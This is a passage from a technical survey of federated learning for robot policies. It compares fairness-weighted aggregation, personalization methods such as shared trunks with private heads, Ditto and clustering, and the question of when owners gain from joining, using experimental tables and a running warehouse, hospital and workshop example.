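| CRAFT | 70.6% | 47.4% | 80.6% | 47.9% |

CRAFT leads by a very wide margin, but the older fairness rules hardly helped the clients they are meant to protect. The agnostic rule did slightly worse than FedAvg even for the worst-off tenth of clients.

Some of CRAFT's gain seems to come from faster learning in general. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, FedAvg with server momentum, which has no fairness mechanism, matched CRAFT's 49.1% for the worst-off tenth, though its mean was 6 points lower. Irshaid and colleagues later tested CRAFT with 100 clients and a small network. At the same degree of skew and with ten clients per round, CRAFT's mean was 74.8% and FedAvg's was 64.4%. For the worst-off tenth, the figures were 58.7% and 43.3%. The improvement is still clear, though much smaller than in the table.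 Wang, Liu and Thuerey also found that equal targets gave higher accuracy than data shares in five of six settings.

FedPCD, the method of Irshaid and colleagues, uses FedAvg's update unchanged if that update gives every client at least a minimum amount of progress. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that gives every client that minimum. It also stores the last update from each client seen in the past ten rounds. With five of 100 clients taking part at a time, the server therefore protects about 43 clients on average, not just the five present. At that rate of participation on the most skewed version of CIFAR-10, FedPCD raised accuracy for the worst-off tenth of clients from FedAvg's 18.7% to 52.9%. When Irshaid and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.01 to 0.1, that accuracy fell to 42.7%.

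These tests all use images, and the right label for an image doesn't depend on who owns it, but the warehouse and the hospital can want different actions for the same camera view. For a single-number action such as clearance, the gradient of the squared error on one view is $(\pi_\theta(o)-a_k)\nabla\pi_\theta(o)$, up to a constant factor. When the policy's action lies between the two owners' preferred ones, their gradients on that view point in opposite directions, and adding parameters doesn't change that. CRAFT can remove conflicts caused by how training changes different parts of the network, but it can't find an update that reduces both owners' error on this view.

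### Weighting robots that are still learning

*Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) applies unequal weights to robot navigation to address the "plateau problem". A robot in an open room soon learns all it can there, but FedAvg keeps giving its updates full weight. Weighting clients by their returns is worse, since easy rooms produce high returns.

Their method, FedDIA, measures how much each client improves the policy it receives. The client runs the shared policy before training, for an average return of $r_k^{\text{pre}}$, and its own trained copy afterwards, for $r_k^{\text{post}}$. The server turns these into an improvement signal and a difficulty signal:

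$$I_k=\text{norm}\big(\max(0,\,r_k^{\text{post}}-r_k^{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad D_k=1-\text{norm}(r_k^{\text{pre}}),$$

where "norm" rescales the values so that the lowest client gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The score and the aggregation weight are

$$s_k=I_k(1+\alpha D_k),\qquad p_k=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\tau)},$$

with $\alpha=\tau=1$ in the main tests. Difficulty only multiplies improvement, so a robot in a hard room that learns nothing scores zero. If nobody improves, all clients get equal weight.

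The eight simulated clients each drove a wheeled robot to a goal across a five-meter square arena. Four arenas were empty, two had 20 randomly placed pillars, and two had a fixed grid of 25 pillars. For example, if the grid clients had the maximum score of 2, the random-pillar clients 0.75, and the empty-arena clients zero, each grid client would get 32% of the weight. The four empty-arena clients together would get about 17%, down from half under FedAvg.

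After 60 rounds, Tun and colleagues tested the policies in all three kinds of arena and in two new ones, one that mixed random and grid pillars and one with walls and gaps. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Empty | Random | Grid | Mixed | Gaps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.2% | 73.1% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 60.2% | 68.7% |
| Weighted by return | 99.9% | 64.1% | 35.9% | 33.7% | 55.6% | 57.9% |
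| FedDIA | 98.5% | 77.4% | 75.1% | 59.7% | 66.8% | 75.5% |
| Alone, empty | 85.9% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 20.1% |
| Alone, random | 95.6% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 48.3% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Alone, grid | 53.9% | 54.7% | 41.5% | 34.3% | 48.3% | 46.5% |

FedDIA's biggest gain over FedAvg was nearly 14 points, in the grid, and it scored less than one point lower in the empty arenas. Grid results varied a lot between runs, though, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points for FedAvg and 7.6 for FedDIA. The results also include clients that trained alone, a comparison that federated robot studies often omit. On average, every kind of client did better in its own arena with FedDIA, and even with FedAvg, than it did alone. However, a client with random pillars gained only 2 points from FedAvg in its own arena, and the policy it trained alone did as well as FedAvg's across all five arenas.

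Tun and colleagues also tested the trained policies in a simulated warehouse and living space. FedDIA succeeded 61.6% of the time in the warehouse and 74.8% in the living space, compared with 49.4% and 61.3% for FedAvg. About a fifth of FedDIA's warehouse trips still ended in a collision.

In another test, one of the two grid clients was defective and took random actions during training. FedDIA's mean was essentially unchanged at 75.6%, while weighting by return gave 67.0% and FedAvg fell to 55.0%, with 33.6% in the grid. FedDIA needs no separate fault detector, because a client whose training fails to improve the policy scores zero and gets the smallest weight of any client, though not a weight of zero. With 40 clients and eight taking part per round, FedDIA also led FedAvg, 42.0% to 33.2%.

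The evidence for the difficulty bonus is weaker. In a smaller test with four clients, improvement alone gave 29.6% and the full formula gave 36.4%, but raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.25 lowered the figure to 22.4%. This uneven pattern looks mostly like noise.

All eight clients had the same reward function: 200 points for reaching the goal, a 40-point penalty for a collision, and smaller terms for progress and smooth driving. Only their arenas differed. They also reported their own returns, which the server accepted without checking. If the hospital gave points for clearance and the warehouse for speed, the server would be comparing improvements measured on different scales. FedDIA also favors useful updates, which may not come from the owners the policy serves badly. A workshop that gets a poor policy and has too little data to improve it would score zero, like the defective robot.

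### What fairer weights can cost

Owners with equal scores may not benefit equally from joining, because they could reach different scores by training alone. Suppose that the warehouse could reach 93% alone, the hospital 50% and the workshop 65%. Policy Y, the fairer one by every measure so far except FedAvg's, leaves the warehouse 13 points worse off than if it had never joined. The warehouse might then leave and take 80% of the data with it. Policy X leaves the workshop 35 points worse off. The usual answer is to measure fairness by each owner's gain instead of its score. PropFair, one of the methods that Carey and Wu review, uses the relative change in each client's performance. But neither X nor Y gives all three owners a gain, so the server would need a third policy, if one exists.

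The reason for a low score also matters, and it can't be determined from a loss value alone. Carey and Wu describe a hospital whose brain-tumor model does badly, perhaps because the hospital sees few patients, lacks the money for good scanners, or has spent too little effort on its images. They think different principles of fairness suit these cases, and that the last might justify giving better results to the hospitals that took more care.

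Protecting the worst-off owner can also lower performance for everyone else. If future tasks follow the data shares, Y completes 775 fewer of every 10,000 than X does. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues measured this kind of tradeoff on a clothing dataset with three clients, one each for shirts, pullovers and T-shirts. Their strongest fairness setting raised accuracy on shirts, the worst category, from 66.0% to 74.7%, but lowered it from 84.5% to 77.9% on pullovers and from 85.9% to 78.7% on T-shirts. In tests by Irshaid and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset, agnostic federated learning had the most even results of all the methods, but its mean accuracy was only 5.6% to 14.6%, compared with 18.3% to 36.5% for the best method. Training also can't overcome the noise in some data, so a rule based only on the highest loss may devote all training to a client it can't help.

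Defenders of fairer weights can reply that such weights often lower average performance only slightly. A moderate $q$ left the average almost unchanged on four datasets, and CRAFT and FedDIA raised it. Those gains were possible because FedAvg had left room for improvement. Once no other policy would be better for every owner, helping the workshop means making another owner's results worse, and someone has to decide how much worse they can get.

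Finally, comparing losses makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Hu and colleagues point out that a client can take over the worst-client objective by adding a constant to its loss or multiplying it, and that the q-fair objective has a milder form of the same weakness. An owner could do this on purpose, or accidentally, by measuring errors in centimeters while the others use meters. FedMGDA+ avoids much of the problem because adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, and scaling every update to the same length cancels a multiplier. This scaling doesn't make the owners' goals comparable, though. Even with success rates, which always run from 0 to 100, the owners would have to agree on whether a dropped box and a trip that passes too close to a patient each count as one failure.

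## The case for keeping part of each policy local

The three owners have to agree on how a dropped box compares with a close pass only because they share one policy. If the hospital's robots run their own policy, the hospital can judge it by its own measure, and the warehouse doesn't have to give up speed. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* makes this argument for reinforcement learning. Each robot works in its own environment, not the average one, so a single compromise policy can be poor for every robot in the group.

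Fully separate policies, however, would lose the benefit of training together. If every client has its own parameters $\theta_k$, nothing in the objective $\sum_k p_kF_k(\theta_k)$ connects the clients, and minimizing it is the same as letting each owner train alone. Personalization methods therefore keep some link between the policies. The shared part is meant to hold skills, such as recognizing and grasping objects, while each owner's goals stay in the local part.

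### Tuning the shared policy at home

The simplest method is to run FedAvg to the end, then let each owner continue training on its own data. The objective in this second phase is $F_k$ alone, so the shared policy matters only as a starting point. The hospital in the clearance example would start at 0.575 meters. Ten gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 would bring the clearance to 1.18 meters, and fifty would bring it within a centimeter of the hospital's preferred 1.5 meters. Each owner decides which data to use and when to stop, and doesn't need to tell the others.

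FedAvg looks for a policy that works well as it is, which may not be the best one to start from. The meta-learning approach in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* trains the starting point directly, by maximizing

$$\frac1n\sum_k J_k\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J_k(\theta)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the policy that client $k$ would have after one step of size $\alpha$ on its own return. The objective is the ordinary average return when $\alpha=0$. During training, each client takes a trial step, runs the adjusted policy to collect new data, and calculates how a different $\theta$ would have improved the result. This calculation requires second derivatives of the return, which took far more data to estimate reliably than the other steps. Leaving them out reduces the data needed, but training then generally settles at a slightly wrong point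 if the clients' returns curve differently.

The starting point is still a compromise. When the hospital's loss is four times as steep as the others, with the usual data weights and $\alpha=0.1$, the best starting point is 0.67 meters, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary average loss. A steep loss produces a large step, so the objective leaves most of the hospital's error for the hospital to correct. That step takes the hospital to 1.00 meters, whereas the same step from 0.86 would have taken it to 1.12. The convergence guarantee also covers only the average over clients, so one owner's adjusted policy may still have plenty of room to improve.

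### Shared layers and private layers

Another option is to split the network. The early layers, often called the trunk, turn camera images and joint positions into features, and the last layers, the head, turn those features into actions. If the server averages only the trunk, each owner keeps its own head. In the clearance example, the head could be a single private number. The hospital's robot would then keep 1.5 meters of clearance and the warehouse's 0.4, even when both cameras show the same scene of a person two meters ahead.

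Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\ \min_{w_k}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(w_k,\Phi(s))-V_k(s)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the shared feature layer, $w_k$ are client $k$'s private weights, and $V_k(s)$ is the return client $k$ can expect from state $s$. A round has three steps:

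1. Each client holds $\Phi$ fixed and takes several training steps on $w_k$.
2. It holds $w_k$ fixed and takes one step on its copy of $\Phi$.
3. The server averages the copies of $\Phi$, with equal weights, and sends the result back.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy falls in proportion to the number of agents. In a small grid world, one agent learned its values in about 50 episodes when learning with the others, compared with more than 150 alone. The proof covers evaluating a fixed policy with linear features and doesn't extend to finding a better policy. They tested finding better policies on ten simulated carts balancing poles of different lengths. Their method earned more reward than the shared policies, but the comparison covers only one randomly chosen agent, so we can't tell whether the worst-served agent gained.

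Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, extend the theory to learning the policies themselves. Every agent in their analysis has a private policy, and a private estimate of how good each state is. The agents share only the building blocks of those estimates:

$$V_k(s)=\phi(s)^\top B\,w_k .$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of $d$ known features, and the shared matrix $B$ condenses them to $r$, so each agent learns $r$ numbers instead of $d$. The bound on the remaining policy gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{TK}$ for $T$ rounds and $K$ agents. To get that rate, however, each agent must collect trajectories in every round, and the length of those trajectories must grow with $K^2$. With more agents, the bound therefore guarantees fewer rounds but not less driving for each robot.

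The theory also assumes that the same $r$ building blocks suffice for every agent, and that together the agents make good use of each block. The guaranteed speed at which they learn $B$ depends on the block they use least. If only the workshop needs a particular block, adding more warehouses weakens the guarantee, because the workshop becomes a smaller part of the average.

Wang, Yang and Su tested private heads on a simulated one-legged robot. Six clients had the same physics and the same goal, but their motors responded to different permutations of the commands. The table gives each method's return as a multiple of what a client achieved alone.

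| Command layouts | Alone | FedAvg | Shared trunk, private heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, three clients each | 1.00 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| Six, one per client | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.63 |

With six layouts, joining FedAvg was worse than staying out, but joining with a private head worked better than it did in the easier case. The private heads compensated for a difference in hardware, and the experiment doesn't show that they would do as well with six different goals.

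The network's designer must decide before training where the shared trunk ends, because the server can only average layers of the same shape. The choice matters a lot for an owner with unusual needs. If the trunk discards the details that distinguish two of the workshop's parts, no private head can recover them.

### FedVLA

Miao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FedVLA*, combine private layers with a new way to weight the clients. Each client keeps its own input layers and its own action head. The shared trunk contains "experts", small subnetworks of which only some process any given piece of input. Clients count how often each expert is active in each layer, and the server compares the counts. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the counts of clients $i$ and $j$, client $i$'s weight in that layer is

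$$p_i=\frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}} .$$

The formula favors typical clients, because it gives each client one weight per layer and the server sends the same trunk to everyone. Miao and colleagues instead describe it as letting similar clients contribute more to each other's updates. If the warehouse and the hospital have a similarity of 0.9, and the workshop has a similarity of 0.3 with either, the warehouse and the hospital each get a weight of 0.37 and the workshop gets 0.27. The workshop gets less because it is unusual, but still much more than the 0.05 it gets when clients are weighted by dataset size, which this formula ignores.

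In the tests, each of the four clients had one task. In simulation, FedVLA succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for FedAvg and 65.0% for training on pooled data. On a physical arm, with chores such as opening a drawer and sorting pill bottles, the same three success rates were 63.3%, 53.3% and 63.4%. The largest gain over FedAvg was in drawer opening, from 60% to 80%.

When the team replaced the expert-based weights with plain averaging and kept everything else, success on the physical arm fell to 26.7%, half of what ordinary FedAvg achieved. Averaging apparently ruins experts that have specialized differently. The team didn't test the method without the private layers or train a client alone, so the results don't show how much the private layers contributed or whether all four owners benefited from joining.

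### Ditto

An owner can also keep a complete private policy and tie it loosely to the shared one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, give client $k$ a private model $v_k$ that minimizes

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-\theta^*\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the finished shared policy. With $\lambda=0$ the client trains alone. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the private model becomes the shared policy. For the hospital, whose own optimum is 1.5 meters, $\lambda=0.1$ gives a clearance of 1.42, $\lambda=1$ gives 1.04, and $\lambda=10$ gives 0.66.

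In practice both models train at the same time. In each round, a client does its usual FedAvg training and then improves $v_k$ with steps of the form

$$v_k\leftarrow v_k-\eta\big(\nabla F_k(v_k)+\lambda(v_k-\theta)\big),$$

and keeps the result. FedProx uses the same penalty, but on the copy that goes back to the server, so it restrains the client for the benefit of the average. Ditto's private model never affects the average. The hospital can therefore choose any $\lambda$ without asking the warehouse, and in the experiments each client with enough data picked its own by checking a few values on held-out examples.

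Li, Hu and colleagues compared Ditto with simpler approaches on FEMNIST and on photos of celebrities (CelebA).

| Dataset | Alone | Shared model | Shared, then fine-tuned | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62.8% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| CelebA | 69.2% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement over each owner training alone came from the shared model. As in the other image tests, the owners disagreed too little for a private model to help much.

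A private model is more useful when others damage the shared one. In a test on clothing images, half of the clients sent corrupted updates, scaled up to dominate the average. The shared model's accuracy fell to 27.5%, while Ditto's private models reached 87.3%, about the same as each client training alone.

### Grouping clients whose updates agree

Clustering gives each group of clients its own shared policy. In general form, the server looks for groups $G_1,\dots,G_C$ and policies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$ that minimize

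$$\sum_{s=1}^C\ \sum_{k\in G_s}p_kF_k(\theta_s).$$

With one group this is FedAvg's objective, and with as many groups as clients everyone trains alone. FedDRMan, the clustering method for robot arms, works like this:

1. Each client receives its group's policy and trains a copy on its own demonstrations. A second copy stays frozen as a "teacher". Extra terms in the loss keep the trained copy's main internal features, and the actions it tends to choose, close to the teacher's.
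2. The server takes each client's total change since the very first round, in one part of the network, and measures the cosine similarity between every pair of clients.
3. It divides the clients into $C$ groups so that similarity is high within groups and low between them.
4. It averages the complete policies within each group, weighted by data.
5. It strengthens the weaker directions in each group's update, a step called spectral rebalancing.

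The last step is meant for skills that only some clients practice, which averaging tends to dilute. A standard decomposition splits the change to a weight matrix into independent directions, each with a strength. The server leaves unchanged the strongest directions that together make up a set share of the total strength, then raises every weaker direction to the level of the weakest one in that group. If the strengths are 6, 3 and 1 and the share is 90%, the first two directions reach it, so the third rises from 1 to 3. The server raises all weak directions this way, whether they carry a rare skill or just noise.

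*FedDRMan* tests this on three LIBERO suites, which vary the objects, the goals or the spatial layout. Each task has 50 demonstrations. In the first tests, five clients held unequal shares of one suite's demonstrations. FedDRMan succeeded on 88% of trials with Object, 72% with Goal and 82% with Spatial. Its mean success rate of 80.7% was 11.6 points above that of FedAvg, the best of the other federated methods.

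That result isn't evidence about clustering, because those runs used a single group. The baseline trained on pooled data is also oddly low, at 54.1% compared with 69.1% for FedAvg. The pooled policy may not have been trained well, so its score can't be used as an upper bound here.

The experiments used clustering when clients from different suites trained together, two from each. The table gives success rates in the same order as the suites in its first column.

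| Suites | Alone | FedAvg | FedVLA | FedDRMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, Goal | 15%, 48% | 18%, 0% | 35%, 60% | 85%, 70% |
| Object, Spatial | 15%, 35% | 18%, 0% | 65%, 30% | 95%, 45% |
| Goal, Spatial | 48%, 35% | 12%, 12% | 40%, 60% | 65%, 55% |
| Object, Goal, Spatial | 15%, 48%, 35% | 2%, 14%, 8% | 55%, 40%, 35% | 75%, 35%, 45% |

FedAvg left the policies almost unable to do their tasks. Most of FedDRMan's improvement over FedAvg comes from grouping the clients. In the Object and Goal test, FedDRMan scored 70% on Object and 60% on Goal without the extra loss terms or the rebalancing, but zero on both when only grouping was removed. The server grouped the two Object clients together and the two Goal clients together in all 30 rounds examined.

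The Goal clients scored only 35% in the last row, compared with 48% alone and 70% when the only other clients were Object clients. This is surprising because, if the server had again separated the suites correctly, the Goal clients would have trained only with each other in both mixed cases. Either the grouping failed with three suites, or a change in the rebalancing setting caused the drop.

The scores cover all ten tasks in a suite, including tasks for which a client had few or no demonstrations. They therefore measure how broad a policy's skills are, and an owner that needs only two of the tasks might rank the methods differently. The researchers also set the number of groups to match the number of suites, which a real server wouldn't know. The owners have no say in which group they join.

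### Sharing behavior instead of policies

*FedGuide* (He and Joshi, 2026) keeps even more local. Each client keeps its entire policy and reward function and shares only a "behavior prior", a model of which actions are common in a given state. The prior is a diffusion model, which learns, without using the reward, to turn random noise into actions like those in the client's recordings.

The server keeps several such models, called experts. In each round it measures how far every client's prior lies from every expert, and finds the cheapest way to spread the clients over the experts so that each expert gets an equal total share. Each expert becomes a weighted average of the priors assigned to it. A client then receives a mixture of the experts, weighted by its own assignment, and trains its policy to minimize

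$$-J_k(\theta_k)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta_k}\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{prior}}\big[-\log\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the client's own return. The second discourages abrupt changes from the previous policy, and the third draws the policy toward actions that are likely under the prior. Unlike an average, a mixture can represent two incompatible habits, such as passing a person on the left and passing on the right.

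However, a prior still encodes goals. If the warehouse's recordings show robots passing 40 centimeters from people, the warehouse's prior includes that habit, and some of it may reach the hospital through the mixture. The hospital's reward can override the habit, but how strongly depends on $\lambda_2$.

He and Joshi ran one of the few tests in which clients' rewards differed. Eight simulated walking or hopping robots had different masses, friction and motor strength, and their reward functions favored speed, low energy use or stability. In the standard version the preferences were similar, with the weight on forward speed varying only from about 0.91 to 1.10 for the hopping and two-legged robots. A "Hard" version widened that range to between 0.75 and 1.34 and varied the penalty for effort more than fivefold. The FedGuide variants had the best final returns in three of the four Hard environments,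 and a rival method did best in the fourth, the hopping robot.

The largest gap was on a two-jointed arm, where clients had different targets, reward preferences and mechanics. FedAvg's returns fell to about −1,000, while the FedGuide variants reached about 100. Gains were much smaller for ten clients with ten different manipulation tasks. FedGuide again did best, but its return rose only from 767 to 939, probably because recordings of pushing a block contain little that helps with opening a door.

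These tests changed rewards and mechanics together, so they can't separate the two effects. The results are given only as averages over clients. None of the compared methods trains each client alone, so part of FedGuide's lead over FedAvg could come from not averaging policies. The method may also fail when rewards differ severely, as He and Joshi warn.

### Small, unusual and new owners

Personalization is hardest for the owners with the least data. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) describes a tradeoff between shared knowledge, which may not fit a client, and what the client learns from its own small dataset, which is unreliable. FedDRMan's results show the problem with small datasets. Success on the Goal suite fell from 80% to 58% when the same demonstrations were split among 20 clients instead of ten.

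Ditto offers a partial answer, because a small owner can stay closer to the shared policy. For a model with one parameter and honest clients that all have $n$ samples, Li, Hu and colleagues show that the best penalty is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a single sample and $\tau^2$ measures how much the clients' true optima differ. If $\sigma^2$ is 1,000 times $\tau^2$, owners with 500 trips each should use $\lambda=2$, and owners with 8,000 should use 0.125. In the first case the shared policy supplies two thirds of the result and the owner's data one third. This is sensible statistics, but it means that a small owner with unusual goals gets less of what it wants than a large one with the same goals.

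A small private part also needs less data. In the one-legged robot experiment, Wang, Yang and Su froze the trunk and trained new heads with 1,031 of the network's 69,895 parameters. The experiment also bears on the risk that local tuning will erase shared skills, which Yadav and colleagues found in fine-tuning robot policies on few demonstrations. The table gives returns on two new tasks, as multiples of the return from training from scratch.

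| New task | Frozen trunk | Whole network tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Normal motor commands | 5.42 | 3.44 |
| Weaker commands than any seen before | 3.50 | 2.21 |

Tuning everything still helped, but it lost much of the advantage, probably because the new head starts out random and its errors disturb the trunk before the head has learned anything useful. Owners can avoid this by freezing the trunk, as long as its features suit their tasks. Ditto's penalty is a softer version of this precaution.

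Clustering can leave an unusual owner by itself. If the workshop's updates resemble nobody else's, the server may put it in a group of one, where it trains alone on 500 trips and loses the general grasping skill it joined for. With too few groups, the workshop instead ends up with poorly matched owners. FedDRMan's tests don't cover an owner this unusual, since every client had a partner from its own suite. A shared trunk is safer for such an owner, because the owner can have an unusual head and still use the common features.

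A new site has no private part yet. Local fine-tuning and Ditto can handle this, because the new owner can run the shared policy on the first day and adapt it later. In navigation tests, the meta-learned starting point of *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* transferred to robots that had not taken part, using about a tenth of the data they would have needed alone. With private heads, the new robot can't act sensibly until it has trained one. The frozen-trunk results above came after 400,000 simulated steps, or about 11 hours at ten actions per second, and a hospital won't want an untrained robot practicing near patients for that long. The new owner could borrow a head from an existing site, but that head would follow the other site's goals.

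## The case for letting owners choose their partners

With private layers and penalties, whoever runs the server still decides who trains with whom. Even if the server groups clients by the similarity of their updates, clients cannot refuse their group. But owners are independent, and some of them compete. If a second logistics company joined, whatever the warehouse's robots learned would also help a rival bidding for the same contracts. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want each owner to judge the policy by its own measure and to be free to stay out, leave, or train in a smaller group.

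### When joining pays

An owner gains from joining only if the policy it gets is better, for its own purposes, than the one it could train alone. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, state this participation condition for software agents built on language models, but it fits robots just as well:

$$U_k(\pi_k^{\text{joined}})-U_k(\pi_k^{\text{alone}})\ge 0\quad\text{for every client }k,$$

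where $U_k$ is client $k$'s own measure of performance. By this test, the warehouse in the earlier example should refuse policy Y, which leaves it 13 points worse off than training alone. A real owner would also subtract the cost of computing and legal review, and a competitor would subtract the harm from improving its rivals' robots.

An owner needs data to check the condition. Yang and colleagues propose that a client accept something from the group only if the measured gain exceeds a safety margin, which shrinks as the number of held-out tests grows. By their formula, an owner that tests a single shared policy on 100 trips needs to see a gain of about 30 percentage points to be 95% sure that it isn't losing. With 1,000 trips, it needs about 9 points. The bound is conservative, but the workshop has only 500 trips and would still struggle to tell whether to stay.

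Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, were among the first to count the clients made worse off by joining. They treated 80,000 Reddit users as clients and trained a shared model to predict the next word of their posts. For 7,377 users (9.2%), this model was less accurate than one trained only on their own posts. These users tended to write short, simple posts that resembled nobody else's. The share of clients made worse off rose to 21% when the server limited the size of each update and added noise for privacy. It rose to 52% when the server took the median of the updates instead of the mean, to limit the influence of malicious clients.

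Local tuning solved most of this problem. After each client adapted the ordinary shared model with the best of several methods, only 28 clients still did worse than they did by training alone. When the shared model was built with median aggregation, 19% of clients still did worse after tuning. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median had entirely excluded these clients' contributions from the shared model, making it a poor starting point for them.

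### Keeping clients from leaving

A server that wants to keep its clients can train for the participation condition directly. Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022), in *To Federate or Not to Federate*, reported that doing so gave 30% to 55% more clients a reason to join than standard methods did. Their full paper, *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (2022), calls the method MaxFL. Each client sets a threshold $\rho_k$, such as the loss it reaches alone, and the server minimizes

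$$\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M\sigma\big(F_k(\theta)-\rho_k\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $M$ is the number of clients. Each term is close to 0 for a satisfied client and close to 1 for a dissatisfied one, so the sum roughly counts the dissatisfied. In the gradient, a client's weight is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is highest when its loss is right at the threshold. The server therefore concentrates on clients that are nearly satisfied or only just satisfied.

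In one test, 100 clients classified images of clothing and could leave from the tenth round on. By the end, FedAvg's model beat the threshold for 4% of clients and MaxFL's for 37%. The q-fair method, which favors clients with high losses, did so for none. But the clients had little at stake, because almost all of them already had an excellent model of their own. When Cho and colleagues let new clients use either their own model or the shared one, whichever met their requirement, average accuracy was 98.3% with SCAFFOLD, whose shared model met the requirement for only 2% of them, and 98.8% with MaxFL.

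In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in which clients decided each round whether to take part, and did so only if the shared model beat their own on held-out data. Under FedAvg, the first average of very different models was poor, so most clients rejected it. The server then had fewer updates, and the next average was worse. Participation ended at between about 1% and 11% across three image datasets.

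Their own method, FedUCA, asks clients what weight they would need:

1. The server tells each client the weight $\alpha_k$ it had in the last average. The client uses this to work out what the average would have been without it, $(\theta-\alpha_k\theta_k)/(1-\alpha_k)$. In the clearance example, the hospital would find that the other two average 0.41 meters.
2. The client mixes its own model back in at different weights, measures the accuracy of each mixture, and fits a simple curve.
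3. It reports the curve and the lowest accuracy it will accept.
4. The server looks for weights that meet as many of these demands as it can, leaving some margin for error.

FedUCA kept participation between 51% and 54%, so nearly half of the clients sat out a typical round. On the more skewed version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 16.6% for FedAvg. Part of the difference comes from FedAvg's bad start, since five rounds of compulsory participation raised its accuracy to 47.7%. FedUCA relies on honest reports, although a client could get a larger weight by demanding more than it needs.

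These tests all used text or images. Wang, Yang and Su's experiment used simulated one-legged robots and gave clients no option to leave, but when every client had a different command layout, a sensible owner would have refused FedAvg and accepted private heads.

### Model-sharing games

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, work out which groups owners would form if they were free to choose. Each owner wants to estimate a number that is right for its own site. The right numbers vary between owners with variance $\sigma^2$, and a single sample has noise of variance $\mu_e$. An owner with $n_j$ samples that works alone has an expected squared error of $\mu_e/n_j$. If it joins a group with $N$ samples in total, and the group averages by data share, its error is

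$$\frac{\mu_e}{N}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}n_i^2+(N-n_j)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The first term is variance, the error from having too little data, which falls as the group grows. The second is bias, the error from using data about other owners' sites, which is smaller for owners that supply a larger share of the group's data.

When all owners have the same number of samples $n$, everyone does best in the "grand coalition" of all owners if $n$ is below $\mu_e/\sigma^2$, and alone if $n$ is above it. With $\mu_e=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, three owners with 5 samples each lower their error from 2 to 1.3 by joining. With 25 samples each, joining doubles their error from 0.4 to 0.8.

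Owners of different sizes can disagree. Take the warehouse, hospital and workshop, with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 trips, and let $\sigma^2=1$ and $\mu_e=2{,}000$, which puts the threshold at 2,000 trips. The formula gives these errors:

| Who trains together | Warehouse | Hospital | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.250 | 1.333 | 4.000 |
| All three | 0.265 | 1.565 | 1.765 |
| Hospital and workshop | 0.250 | 1.125 | 2.125 |
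| Warehouse and workshop | 0.242 | 1.333 | 2.007 |
| Warehouse and hospital | 0.260 | 1.629 | 4.000 |

The warehouse does better alone than in the full group, so it prefers to leave. The workshop wants it to stay, because the full group is the workshop's best option by a clear margin. If the warehouse leaves, the hospital and the workshop still gain from training together, but the workshop's error rises from 1.77 to 2.13.

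The hospital and workshop may not stay together, because the warehouse and workshop would both do better as a pair. The workshop is too small to bias the warehouse's result by much. This pairing would leave the hospital alone, and no set of owners could then form a new group that suits all its members better, which game theorists call core stability. However, the warehouse gains only 0.008 from the pairing, so a small drawback to taking part would keep it out, and the hospital and workshop would then stay together.

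Donahue and Kleinberg show that personalization removes much of the conflict. If each owner blends the shared model with its own in the best proportion, joining always beats working alone. In the example, the errors in the full group fall to 0.23, 0.82 and 1.31, and every owner does better there than in any smaller group. But the full group isn't always best. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, three small owners have slightly lower error among themselves (0.278) than with a much larger fourth (0.280). If owners can choose a separate weight for every other owner's model, they all do best in the full group. However, this requires access to one another's individual models, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

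The game assumes that owners know how much data they have but not how their sites differ. But the hospital knows that it wants more clearance than the others, so it has more reason to leave than these averages suggest.

### Exaggerating to move the average

An owner that stays can still try to get more than its share. The server can't see the data, so it has to trust the sample count and update that each client reports. If the hospital claimed 3,000 trips instead of 1,500, the average clearance would rise from 0.575 to 0.70 meters. A rule that weights clients by their losses gives them a reason to exaggerate those losses, and FedDIA's reliance on self-reported returns has the same weakness.

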